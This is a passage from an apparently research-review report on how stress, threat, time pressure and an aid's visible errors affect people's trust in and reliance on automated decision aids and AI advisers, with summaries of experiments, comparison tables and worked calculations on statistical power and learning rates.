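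The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the students' actual results. Another made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to use their own predictions or the model's for all ten predictions in a new round. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

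Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. In the group that saw both sets of predictions, the model missed by an average of 23.1 percentiles and the participants by 26.7. Across the whole study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves.

On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not reliably reduce participants' confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human, so people may need to trust an algorithm more than themselves before they will use it.

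A wider gap in accuracy did not remove the effect. Two of the studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants recruited online, asked people to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's errors were about half as large as the participants'. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who could compare human and model performance during the practice stage saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

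Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for predictions within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than five. These participants were more confident in their own predictions than those paid under stricter rules, and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model was about the same. This fits the argument that stress could increase reliance on automation by lowering self-confidence.

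### Errors by current AI systems

Later research broadly supports the claim that errors reduce trust and use, but less often the claim that people prefer humans. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Renier and colleagues in which people were quicker to lose trust in algorithms after errors, however severe the errors were. People may have little tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes because they want perfect predictions, an explanation that *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes to earlier work by Dietvorst's group.

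People's response to generative AI errors can be fairly mild. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten diagrams drawn by an AI tool, of which one, three or five had errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

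If the tool kept failing at the rate participants had seen, a chance to use it would be worth about 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but participants' bids fell by only 6. This comparison is rough, because success also depended on the prompts participants wrote and some people avoid gambles. Still, it suggests that people undervalued the tool after one error and changed their opinion too little as errors increased. Every participant saw at least one error, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the first one lowered bids.

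People also have to find out about an error before it can affect their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five questions with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, on topics such as physics, probability and logic. They instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

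In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. In the fifth conversation, 95 percent adopted the adviser's answer if it had been right all four times before, 80 percent if it had been right twice, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, 128 students were not told the correct answers, and the adviser's record made little difference. The corresponding figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent.

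Another of the experiments compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers. People could again see an adviser's mistakes, which reduced their use of the AI's answers more than their use of the human advisers' answers. They adopted the AI's answer in 90 percent of final conversations if it had always been right before, and in 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent.

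This resembles the pattern that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but people initially trusted the AI more than the human advisers. They adopted the AI's answer in 83 percent of their first disagreements with it, compared with 50 percent for human advisers, and even after a mixed record it was no less persuasive than the humans. The human advisers were ordinary participants told to defend an assigned answer, so the comparison doesn't show how people would treat a human expert. The results suggest that people are very ready to follow an AI at first but lose a lot of trust in it when they see it make mistakes.

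### Whether stress makes errors matter more

None of these experiments on errors compared stressed people with calm ones. They show that people can turn against an aid after it errs, but not that stress makes this more likely. To test that, researchers have to vary both stress and errors, so that some calm and some stressed participants see an aid fail while others in each group see it work.

Stress might make people more skeptical of an aid in general, or it might make them react more strongly to its errors. Suppose calm people follow an aid's advice 80 percent of the time before it makes a visible error and 60 percent afterwards. If stressed people follow it 70 percent of the time before the error and 50 percent afterwards, they are more skeptical throughout, but the error lowers their reliance by the same 20 points. If they follow it 80 percent of the time before and 40 percent afterwards,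 stress has no effect until the aid errs, and then the drop is 40 points instead of 20. An experimenter who compared only calm people before an error with stressed people after one would see a drop in both cases and could not tell which explanation was right. McGuire and Bernkopf are among the few researchers who varied both stress and the aid's reliability.

Fear and an aid's poor performance are also hard to separate outside the laboratory, because the conditions that frighten people often make aids fail. Heavy smoke can alarm a firefighter and also confuse a robot's sensors. If the firefighter stops using the robot, an observer might blame fear when the cause was the robot's poor performance, which might have led a calm person to stop using it too.

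Stress may make an aid's errors matter more. If threatened people give bad news its full weight, as in the factory game, they should be less inclined to excuse an aid's mistake. But in an emergency, they may notice the mistake too late or not at all. Their own mistakes are also bad news, so a frightened pilot who misreads an instrument might lose more confidence in herself than in the autopilot and leave it on.

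## The case that there is no general effect

According to a third view, stress and threat have no fixed effect on trust or reliance. In this view, much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing trust ratings with behavior, and much of the rest comes from samples too small to be conclusive.

On this view, stress can still have real effects in particular situations. A time limit might make people rely more on one aid and less on another, and the average of those effects would not be accurate for either aid.

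### Two experiments with the same task

In a computer task called Convoy Leader, a participant chooses a route for a military convoy through hostile territory. An automated map shows information about the danger on each route, and a human adviser recommends one. Two research groups used this task to study risk and came to different conclusions.

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, gave 40 participants scenarios with a low, moderate or high chance of attack. Participants followed the human adviser less when the risk was higher. Lyons and Stokes took this to suggest that participants relied more on the map, but participants reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on the human relative to the map.

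The drop in reliance on the human may have been due to the advice itself more than to a preference for machines. The adviser gave no reasons, and in the high-risk scenario the advice always conflicted with the map's record of earlier attacks. A sensible person might reject such advice from either an officer or a computer.

*In Automation We Trust?*, the 2016 survey of 126 undergraduates by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, used a single scenario. A map marked past bombings and areas of insurgent activity and showed three routes, one of them clearly the safest. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended another route, and nobody recommended the third. After choosing a route, participants rated the risk, their workload, and their trust in the map and in the officer.

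Participants who saw more risk trusted the officer more, but trusted the map no more or less. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. These links were modest. For each standard deviation increase in reported workload, trust in the map was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, after allowing for perceived risk and how trusting the person was in general. General trustingness predicted trust in both the map and the officer better than either perceived risk or workload did.

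The two experiments have little in common, although Pearson and colleagues describe their result as directly contrary to that of Lyons and Stokes. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded what people chose. Pearson and colleagues gave everyone the same danger and compared people who perceived it differently. They randomly varied only whether participants saw the map first, the officer first, or both together.

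Correlations like these don't show what caused what. Someone who found the officer convincing might have taken the danger more seriously as a result. Someone who distrusted the map might have worked harder to choose a route, and so reported a higher workload. The workload questionnaire also suited the task poorly. For example, it included a question about physical effort, although participants only had to use a mouse and keyboard. Answers to its questions also did not agree well with one another.

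Even without these problems, both results could be true of the same person. Suppose she rates her trust in each adviser separately, giving the map 4 out of 5 and the officer 2. When the danger increases, her trust in the officer rises to 3, perhaps because she values a soldier's experience more. She can take only one route, and she takes the map's because she still trusts it more. Her ratings would support Pearson and colleagues, but her choice would not show any greater reliance on the officer.

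Pearson and colleagues recommend that later experiments measure trust and reliance together. They also point out that Lyons and Stokes had few participants, and that inconsistent advice from the human in one scenario could have affected choices in the next.

### How trust and behavior come apart

People can change how much they rely on an aid without reporting any change in trust, even when they are not under stress. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) analyzed data from 80 online workers who judged whether images contained more blue or orange squares. The colors were split 51 to 49, so the task was hard. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's answer, and then answered again.

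For half the participants, the aid was right 50 percent of the time on the first 50 images, and its accuracy rose by ten percentage points with each further set of 50 until it made no errors. For the other half, it started perfect and got worse at the same pace. The switch rate tended to rise by about 0.02 per set in the first group and fall by about 0.03 in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

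Participants rated their trust after every ten images. The ratings did not reliably change in either group, even though the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. With only two possible answers, 50% is no better than a coin toss. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which Holland and colleagues built on, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

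These results are unusual but not unique. Patton found that trust and use generally rise together when an aid becomes more reliable, but *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites two other papers for the point that an aid's reliability can change without a matching change in trust or use. Holland and colleagues suspect that their participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance. Without that feedback, participants would also have found it hard to judge the aid.

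People may have followed the better aid more without trusting it more, by switching to its answer whenever they felt unsure of their own. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and wrong answers are more often guesses. An aid that is right half the time also disagrees with many correct answers, which people tend to hold more firmly. Switching when unsure would therefore produce a higher switch rate with the better aid. Stress could also raise the switch rate by making people less sure of their first answers.

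People can also rely on AI while openly distrusting it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants rated how much they trusted AI with delegated work before starting a session with it. Their ratings were related to how well they understood the work and how they felt about it, but not to how complete or valid the graded result was. The participant least comfortable with delegating, a designer working outside their own field, said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to."

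Stress may also change how closely trust and behavior are linked. In Daly's simulation of air command, trust in the aid predicted its use less well when the workload was high. McGuire and Bernkopf found weak evidence of the reverse. The money participants entrusted to the more reliable of two AI partners correlated with reliance at 0.29 in the stressed group and 0.12 in the other. With about 40 people in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance.

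### Fear, haste and lack of sleep

The third view predicts that different kinds of strain will have different effects, and experiments on emotion, time pressure and fatigue mostly support this.

In the doctoral dissertation *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (University of Missouri–St. Louis), Shirase (2026) studied whether happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear affect how people use an aid for screening x-ray images. The emotions had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general tendency to trust strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

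This is limited evidence against a large effect of fear. Shirase reports inducing "certain emotional states", which may not include fear. General fear may also differ from the fear that this particular aid will make a mistake and hurt someone. And experiments with similar tasks have had conflicting results about the effect of mood. In an earlier experiment that also used x-ray screening, people who had watched videos chosen to make them happy trusted the system more.

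Monroe and Vangsness (2022), in *The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust*, asked participants to find their way through mazes under time pressure, with help from a navigation aid of varying reliability. Maze difficulty and stress from time pressure both significantly affected trust. A stress effect in either direction contradicts the claim that stress never matters, but it is compatible with the claim that stress has no fixed direction of effect.

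The experiment also shows how easily researchers can confuse trust with reliance. Monroe and Vangsness report that trust depended on how the aid responded to its errors, but their evidence is about reliance: participants were slightly less likely to follow an aid that corrected itself. A participant might distrust such an aid, or might be waiting to see whether it would change its instructions again.

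Lack of sleep can make people more careful with an automated aid. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) had people supervise a simulated industrial process with an aid that helped them identify and manage faults. Each person did this once during the day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake. When short of sleep, they were less complacent about the aid and less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an aid's output without enough checking.

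One would expect the opposite if tired people always took the easiest option. Reichenbach and colleagues think participants compensated for their condition by paying more attention to possible failures of the aid. The extra care hurt their performance on a second task they had to do at the same time. Someone with a ten-second limit can't compensate this way, because there is no spare time to move from one task to another.

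Time pressure is the hardest case for the third view, because several experiments found that it increases reliance on automation. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants decided whether faces matched with help from a simulated facial recognition system. They followed the system most when they had the least time. Time pressure did not significantly increase how often they accepted its mistakes, but the system made so few that the experiment might have missed a real increase. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from Rice and Keller's 2009 experiment. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. When hurried, they tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid.

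These results are compatible with there being no general effect. Time limits may usually increase reliance on good aids, although at least one experiment found less dependence under time pressure. Even if they do, that is little evidence about the effects of fear or fatigue. The choice of measure also matters. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions, with more time pressure towards the end. Under pressure, participants called on the automation significantly more often, but their strategies did not significantly change. Whether an experimenter reported greater reliance or no effect would therefore depend on which of the two they recorded.

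### Comparing the main experiments

The table below lists six experiments that relate stress or threat to trust or behavior. "No clear change" means any difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Experiment | Year | Stressor | Sample | Trust | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daly | 2002 | Higher workload | 40 | No clear change | People warned about the aid accepted more of its advice |
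| Lyons and Stokes | 2011 | Higher risk of attack in a simulation | 40 | No clear change in stated intentions | Followed the human adviser less |
| Pearson and colleagues | 2016 | Risk and workload as participants rated them | 126 | Lower with workload, unrelated to risk | Not reported |
| McGuire and Bernkopf | 2023 | Trier Social Stress Test | 80 | Higher | No clear change overall |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 2026 | Ten-second time limit | 28 | Not measured | Moved further toward the AI's estimates |
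| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | Imagined pandemic emergency | 36 | Lower | No clear change |

Four of these experiments recorded both behavior and an attitude or intention, and the two did not clearly change together in any of them. Stress had opposite effects on trust in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment and that of Yang and colleagues, but neither found a clear overall change in how often people switched to the AI's answer.

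A significant effect of stress on trust but not on behavior does not show that the two effects differ, because the experiment may have measured behavior less precisely. Yang and colleagues calculated trust from 12 questionnaire items but each switch rate from at most five choices. If the adviser disagreed with a participant on three of those choices, the only possible switch rates were 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Detecting a moderate effect with such a coarse measure requires many participants.

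### What a small experiment can detect

Suppose an experimenter compares a stressed group with a calm group of the same size. The usual practice is to call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. The smallest true difference that the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting is then roughly:

detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 / number of people per group)

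The answer is in standard deviations of the scores within a group. The figure of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured difference must be about 1.96 times its standard error to count as significant, and the true difference must be larger than that by another 0.84 standard errors for the experiment to get a significant result four times out of five.

The formula gives 0.63 standard deviations with 40 people per group and 1.14 with 12. The exact figure for 12 is about 1.2, because such a small sample also gives only a rough estimate of how much people vary.

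An effect of 1.2 standard deviations is very large. It would be a difference of about 0.9 points on the seven-point trust questionnaire that Yang and colleagues used, or about 0.4 in the switch rate when participants chose supplies for a group, such as a rise from 0.3 to 0.7. If stress had raised that switch rate from 0.3 to 0.45, an experiment with 12 people per group would probably have missed it, so the null result rules out only very large effects.

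Small samples also make significant results misleading. If stress really lowered trust by 0.4 standard deviations, and many laboratories tested this with 12 people per group, only about 15 percent of them would get a significant result. To get one, a laboratory would have to measure a difference of at least 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the true effect. Every laboratory with a significant result would therefore have overestimated the effect by chance.

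With 40 people per group, about 42 percent of laboratories would detect the same effect. They would need to measure a difference of only 0.45 to detect it, so they would usually exaggerate it less. A laboratory would need about 100 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

If the true effect is tiny, a statistically significant result can have the wrong sign. Suppose stress raises trust by only 0.1 standard deviations. With 12 people per group, about 6 percent of experiments would produce a significant result, and roughly a quarter of those would show trust falling. If researchers mostly published their significant results, readers would see some experiments in which stress seemed to raise trust greatly and others in which it seemed to lower it greatly.

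Chance could explain part of the conflict over trust, but probably not all of it. Researchers have published several null results, so the literature does not consist only of chance findings. Chance is also a poor explanation for the results on time pressure, because most of them agree.

Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. If stress has no effect, ten independent tests at the 5 percent significance level still have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. This is a reason to be cautious about effects that appear in only one subgroup, such as the effects of stress on reliance that McGuire and Bernkopf found only among men.

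Testing each person both with and without the stressor can reveal smaller effects than splitting the same number of people into two groups. Rosbach and colleagues tested their 28 pathology experts this way, so differences in how trusting the experts generally were did not blur the comparison. Judging from the spread of their results, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in reliance of about 0.07 on their scale from 0 to 1. With two groups of 14, the change would have had to be about 0.14 to have the same chance of being detected, more than twice the 0.06 they observed. Testing people twice works less well for stressors that depend on surprise, such as an unexpected arithmetic test in front of a hostile panel.

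Larger samples matter even more for learning when stress raises reliance and when it lowers it. Suppose stress raises reliance on a reliable aid by 0.4 standard deviations and has no effect on reliance on an unreliable one. An experiment with only the reliable aid would need about 200 people in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. An experiment with both aids would need about 800 to have the same chance of detecting that the effect differs between them, with separate people in each of the four conditions.

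## Aid reliability and visible errors

Stress might make people rely more on an aid that has always worked and stop using one they have seen fail. The aid's reliability would then be a moderator, a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect, and experiments with reliable and unreliable aids would give conflicting results.

People under stress can still tell a good aid from a bad one, at least when they see the results of its advice. But there is little direct evidence that an aid's record determines whether stress raises or lowers reliance. It is also unclear whether stress makes people slower or faster to learn from an aid's errors. The speed of learning matters most just after the aid's first mistake.

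### When people should rely more under stress

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time when calm and 65 percent of the time under stress. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time is more accurate than the person in both states, so the person should always follow it. An aid that is right 60 percent of the time is less accurate in both, so the person should ignore it. An aid that is right 70 percent of the time is more accurate only when the person is stressed, so the person should follow it only then.

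The choice matters only when the person and the aid disagree. With the 70 percent aid, the stressed person is wrong and the aid is right on 0.35 × 0.70, or 24.5 percent, of questions, and the reverse is true on 0.65 × 0.30, or 19.5 percent. They therefore disagree on 44 percent of questions, and the aid is right on 24.5/44, or 56 percent, of those. The table shows how often the aid is right in such disagreements for each combination.

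| Aid's accuracy | Disagreements the aid gets right, person calm | Disagreements the aid gets right, person stressed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 83% |
| 70% | 37% | 56% |
| 60% | 27% | 45% |

These percentages assume that the person and the aid make errors independently. The advice about whom to follow holds even if they don't. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and over many such disagreements the more accurate one is right more often.

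Relying more on an aid under stress can therefore be sound, but only for some aids. In the example, stress lowers the person's accuracy from 80 to 65 percent, so it changes the right choice only when the aid's accuracy is between those two figures. The real loss may be much smaller, as it was in the puzzle experiment by Doroc and colleagues, and stress would then rarely change whether the person or the aid is more accurate.

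An emergency may reduce the aid's accuracy as well as the person's. Suppose smoke cuts the aid's accuracy from 90 percent to 60, while stress cuts the person's from 80 percent to 65. The person should then follow the aid normally but ignore it in the fire. If smoke cuts the aid's accuracy only to 75 percent, the person should keep following it. Experimenters who frighten people usually keep the aid's accuracy the same, so a participant who becomes more skeptical may look mistaken, even though the same skepticism could be wise in a real fire.

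People seldom know these percentages and have to estimate them from experience, often wrongly even when calm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) notes that operators frequently rely too little on alarm systems, and so do worse with the alarm's help than the alarm would do alone. If stress made such operators rely more on the alarm, it might correct this mistake.

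### A reliable and an unreliable partner

McGuire and Bernkopf varied both stress and the aid's reliability. Each of their 80 participants worked with two AI partners, which alternated every ten trials. ALEX was right 90 percent of the time and SAML 60 percent. The experimenters introduced both as about 90 percent reliable, so only SAML fell short of expectations. They had explained in a 2019 plan, *The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions*, that they wanted to know whether stress weakens people's ability to use feedback when an aid is less reliable than they expect.

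Participants practiced 20 trials with each partner, took the Trier Social Stress Test or its placebo version, and then did 100 trials. Half knew that correct answers earned money and could see their earnings on the screen. The others earned the same amount without knowing it.

McGuire and Bernkopf predicted that stress would raise reliance and leave trust unchanged. Instead, stressed participants said they trusted both partners, ALEX and SAML, more, by very roughly 0.6 standard deviations (p = 0.009). Participants switched to ALEX's answers much more often than to SAML's, but stress had no clear overall effect on this difference or on how often they switched.

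It is hard to say why only trust rose. Participants who had just faced an unfriendly panel may have felt warmly toward a partner that did not judge them, but they gave their ratings at the end of the session, after 100 trials with the partners. Stress did not seem to weaken the link between their trust and the partners' performance. In a game at the end, participants chose how much money to entrust to each partner. The amount they gave ALEX correlated with their rating of its reliability at 0.70 in the stressed group and 0.46 in the other group.

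Another limitation of the experiment as a test of good and bad aids is that even SAML was probably more accurate than the participants. They chose among three options on each trial and at first disagreed with their partner 56 percent of the time. If their errors were independent of the partner's and fell evenly on the two wrong options, their first answers were right only about half the time. When the two disagreed, SAML would then have been right 50 percent of the time and the participant 33 percent, with both wrong in the rest. ALEX would have been right 86 percent of the time and the participant 10 percent.

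This rough estimate suggests that participants would have earned more by always switching to either partner's answer. McGuire and Bernkopf describe reliance on SAML, which stayed between 51 and 60 percent, as in line with its 60 percent reliability. But if a partner is right more often than the participant when they disagree, the best policy is to follow it every time rather than match reliance to reliability, unless the participant knows which of their own answers are especially good. The experiment therefore shows how stress affects reliance on a very helpful aid and a slightly helpful one, but not on one that people should ignore.

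Among men who did not know about the reward, those under stress relied less on ALEX than those who were not (p = 0.034). This was the only sign that stress changed reliance. Stressed men who knew about the reward relied on ALEX 27 percentage points more than on SAML, compared with 10 points more for stressed men who did not know. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that stress made unmotivated men worse at noticing how well each partner performed.

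This is weak evidence. COVID closures ended recruitment before the researchers reached their planned sample, and only 17 participants were women, too few to compare with the men. The researchers looked at the men separately only where the men's results differed from the whole group's, which favors surprising findings. Even for the men alone, they could have found an effect of stress with either partner, with or without the reward, so they had four chances of a false positive.

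The comparison also involved only 31 men, so the measured difference of 0.81 standard deviations probably exaggerates any real effect. Stress had no clear effect on reliance in the whole sample, so the pattern in men would have to be replicated before researchers could rely much on it.

### Risk, false alarms and misses

An aid can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real problem, and people respond differently to each. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft while a second system gave warnings. Half were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk one. Everyone used both a 90 percent reliable version of the warning system and a 60 percent reliable one. For some participants its errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly misses.

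More false alarms changed only how people responded to the system's warnings, while more misses changed only how they behaved when it was silent. This makes sense because a false alarm is a reason to doubt warnings, and a miss is a reason to doubt that silence means nothing is wrong. A pilot who has heard several false warnings may ignore the next one but still relax when there is none.

Chancey and Handley also asked whether false alarms changed people's responses by lowering their trust. They measured three parts of trust, based on how well the system performed, how it worked and what it was for. Individual parts of trust helped explain the effects of false alarms only in the high-risk group. That fits the claim that people need trust only when something is at stake. With little at stake, people might ignore a faulty alarm just because answering it interrupts their work.

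The difference between the risk groups is uncertain, because a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. In *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019) review earlier work and write that this experiment found no significant role for risk in how the two kinds of error affect trust. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), appears to describe the same experiment and reports that higher reliability led to higher trust.

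Zhao and colleagues planned a driving experiment and predicted that errors would reduce trust in an aid less when the risk was high. They reasoned that drivers would see a curvy road as harder for the car's automation than a straight one, and so would forgive more mistakes there. This contradicts the intuition that people are least forgiving when an error could hurt them. Both could be true, since a dangerous situation can excuse an error and also make people fear the next one. For example, drivers might forgive a car that missed an obstacle in fog but still refuse to let it drive in fog again.

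Signs of danger can also keep people responding to an alarm that has often been false. *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) studied the tendency to respond less to such alarms, using spoken ones. People reacted more appropriately to alarms they perceived as urgent, and urgency changed how much unreliability hurt their performance. Someone who hears an urgent voice may feel that ignoring a real alarm would be too dangerous, although an urgent voice is not the same as a frightening situation.

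In *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a George Mason University dissertation, Satterfield (2016) compared trust in an autonomous teammate under low and high risk. Another study in the dissertation examined whether experience with the automation changed the effect of risk. People trusted the automation less after it failed during training, but the evidence on whether trust also fell with higher risk was mixed.

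Satterfield's result on failures agrees with the experiments that studied errors without added stress. It suggests that training can prevent complacency by showing people that an aid can fail. But if an aid fails once in ten uses and trainees see it fail five times in ten, they may learn to reject an aid that would have helped them. The two findings don't show whether a failure reduces trust more when the risk is high.

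### Whether stress slows or speeds learning

McGuire and Bernkopf set out the argument that stress slows learning. To learn that an aid is worse than expected, people have to notice its errors, combine them with what they remember of its record, and use the result in their next decision. These steps depend on the prefrontal cortex, which stress impairs. If so, people under stress will keep relying on a bad aid for longer.

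Some learning experiments support this, although none involved an automated aid. In *Acute stress blunts prediction error signals in the dorsal striatum*, 37 men learned to make choices that won or lost money while in a brain scanner, both under stress and while calm. Stress weakened the response to prediction errors (differences between what a person expected and what happened) in the dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in learning which actions bring rewards.

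In *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, Laycock (2025) found the opposite of what this argument predicts. In the study, 100 people tried to find their way out of a virtual building twice, once while it seemed to be collapsing and once with no danger. They made 120 choices among three doors. One door opened 70 percent of the time and the other two 30 percent, and the best door changed without warning after every 30 choices.

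Laycock used a standard model of learning, in which people adjust their expectations after each result:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation)

The result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A learning rate of 0 means a person ignores new results, and a rate of 1 means only the latest result counts. Laycock predicted a lower rate under threat, but the estimate was 0.59 in the collapsing building and 0.51 in the safe one.

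The full model, which allows for uncertainty in each person's estimated learning rate, gives a probability of about 92 percent that the rate was higher under threat. A conventional test on the estimates gives a p-value below 0.001, but it overstates the certainty because it treats the estimates as exact. The threatening building was also dark, and participants had to use a flashlight, so poor visibility may have affected their choices. The faster learning did not clearly help or hurt participants, who opened an average of 53.7 doors under threat and 54.2 without it.

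Laycock thinks studies may disagree because they differ in how the threat relates to the task. In the collapsing building, participants who found a locked door learned something about their chance of escape. In many other experiments, the threat has nothing to do with the task. Laycock describes a 2020 experiment by Paret and Bublatzky in which participants thought they might get electric shocks whatever they chose. When the better option changed, they kept choosing the old one more often under threat. Danger might distract people and slow their learning about unrelated things, but speed up their learning about things that could help them escape.

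That explanation fits these two experiments, but the wider evidence is mixed. In *Aversive anticipations modulate electrocortical correlates of decision-making and reward reversal learning*, the threat of a shock changed brain activity but not performance on a similar task. *Comparison between the Effects of Acute Physical and Psychosocial Stress* reports that laboratory stressors unrelated to the task improved learning from positive feedback. If unrelated stress always distracted people, it should have made their learning worse.

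Stress may also affect learning from good and bad results differently. In another of Laycock's experiments, participants did a gambling task in a virtual building. Threatened participants reacted more strongly to gains than unthreatened participants did, but not clearly more strongly to losses. They also switched between options more and did worse. If people treat aids the same way, those under threat would gain trust in an aid after it was right faster than they would lose trust after it was wrong. In the factory game that Globig and colleagues used, however, threat made people quicker to accept bad news, which suggests the opposite.

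Stress may also change how people learn from an error, not just how quickly. Park, Lee and Chey (2017), in *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, found that stress made people's learning more habit-like after bad outcomes but not after good ones. Habit-like learning means avoiding whatever came before a bad result without considering why it happened. If a navigation system sends drivers down a road that closed an hour ago, a calm driver might excuse the error, but one who learned by habit would count it as another failure.

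### After an aid's first error

The two views make different predictions about someone who has come to expect an aid to be right 90 percent of the time and then sees it make a mistake. The table applies the learning formula to that person. The learning rates of 0.51 and 0.59 come from Laycock's experiment, while 0.20 is an invented figure for someone who is learning more slowly because of stress.

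| Learner | Learning rate | Expectation after one error | After a correct answer | After another correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed by stress | 0.20 | 72% | 78% | 82% |
| Not under threat | 0.51 | 44% | 73% | 87% |
| Sped up by threat | 0.59 | 37% | 74% | 89% |

If stress slows learning, a stressed person should barely react to the error and probably keep following the aid. If threat speeds learning, a threatened person should lose more confidence in the aid than a calm one, but also regain it sooner. After two correct answers, the threatened person has more confidence in the aid than the calm or stressed person. An experimenter who measured reliance only right after the error would see skepticism that might be gone a few trials later.

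This recovery depends on the person continuing to see the aid's answers. Suppose people are right 65 percent of the time under stress and stop using the aid when they expect it to do worse. Everyone in the table except the slow learner would then stop using it after its first error. They can still see it being right and return to it if its advice stays on the screen. But if they have switched it off, they learn nothing more about it, so faster learning could turn a brief loss of confidence into lasting disuse of a good aid.

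How strongly people should react to an error depends on what it shows about the aid's reliability. For example, an aid might be either good, right 90 percent of the time, or poor, right 60 percent of the time, with odds of 9 to 1 that it is good. A poor aid errs four times as often, so one error cuts those odds to 9 to 4. The chance that the aid is good is still 69 percent, and the person should expect it to be right about 81 percent of the time, down from 87 percent before the error. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (0.90/0.60), so it takes more than three correct answers to make up for one error.

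By this standard, both of Laycock's learning rates would be far too high for an aid whose reliability stays the same. They suit tasks where the best choice keeps changing, as it did with the doors. In Laycock's simulations, fast learners did better when a choice gave consistent results until it suddenly stopped working, while slow learners did better over long stable periods in which even good choices sometimes failed. A pilot should therefore learn fast when an instrument has just broken, but not when it is occasionally wrong by chance.

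*Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility* links anxiety under seemingly uncontrollable stress to a stronger expectation that conditions will change. Someone who expects change could mistake a chance error for a sign that the aid has stopped working.

An early mistake can hurt trust when people are hurried. In *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?*, participants made a series of decisions under a time limit in a simulated self-driving car, and an error by the car's AI at the beginning significantly affected their trust. But the result does not show whether calm participants with plenty of time would have reacted less strongly.

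One aid's errors can also damage trust in others. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones. An automated system labeled the vehicles in the drones' photographs as friendly or enemy. For some students, the labels were always right for three of the drones but right only 70 percent of the time for the fourth. Students who received neither the accuracy figures nor feedback on their answers gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked their photographs about equally often. Those who received both matched their trust to each drone's accuracy much better, but their performance improved only a little.

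The students were not under any special stress, but if threat makes people react more strongly to an error, the operator could lose the help of three good drones because of one faulty one. McGuire and Bernkopf's participants avoided this mistake even under stress, since they relied much more on ALEX than on SAML. However, they had only two partners to keep track of, and each had a name.

We can't tell from McGuire and Bernkopf's results whether stress slows or speeds learning. Stressed men with no known reward relied less on ALEX, perhaps because they learned more slowly and didn't notice how good it was, or perhaps because they learned faster and overreacted to its occasional errors. Averages over many trials can't distinguish these explanations, but the choices just after each error could. Participants had also practiced with both partners before the stress test, so they may have learned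 which was better while still calm. Similarly, people who watch a robot make mistakes before an alarm sounds learn about it while calm, then have to use what they learned when they are frightened.

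## Robots that fail before an evacuation

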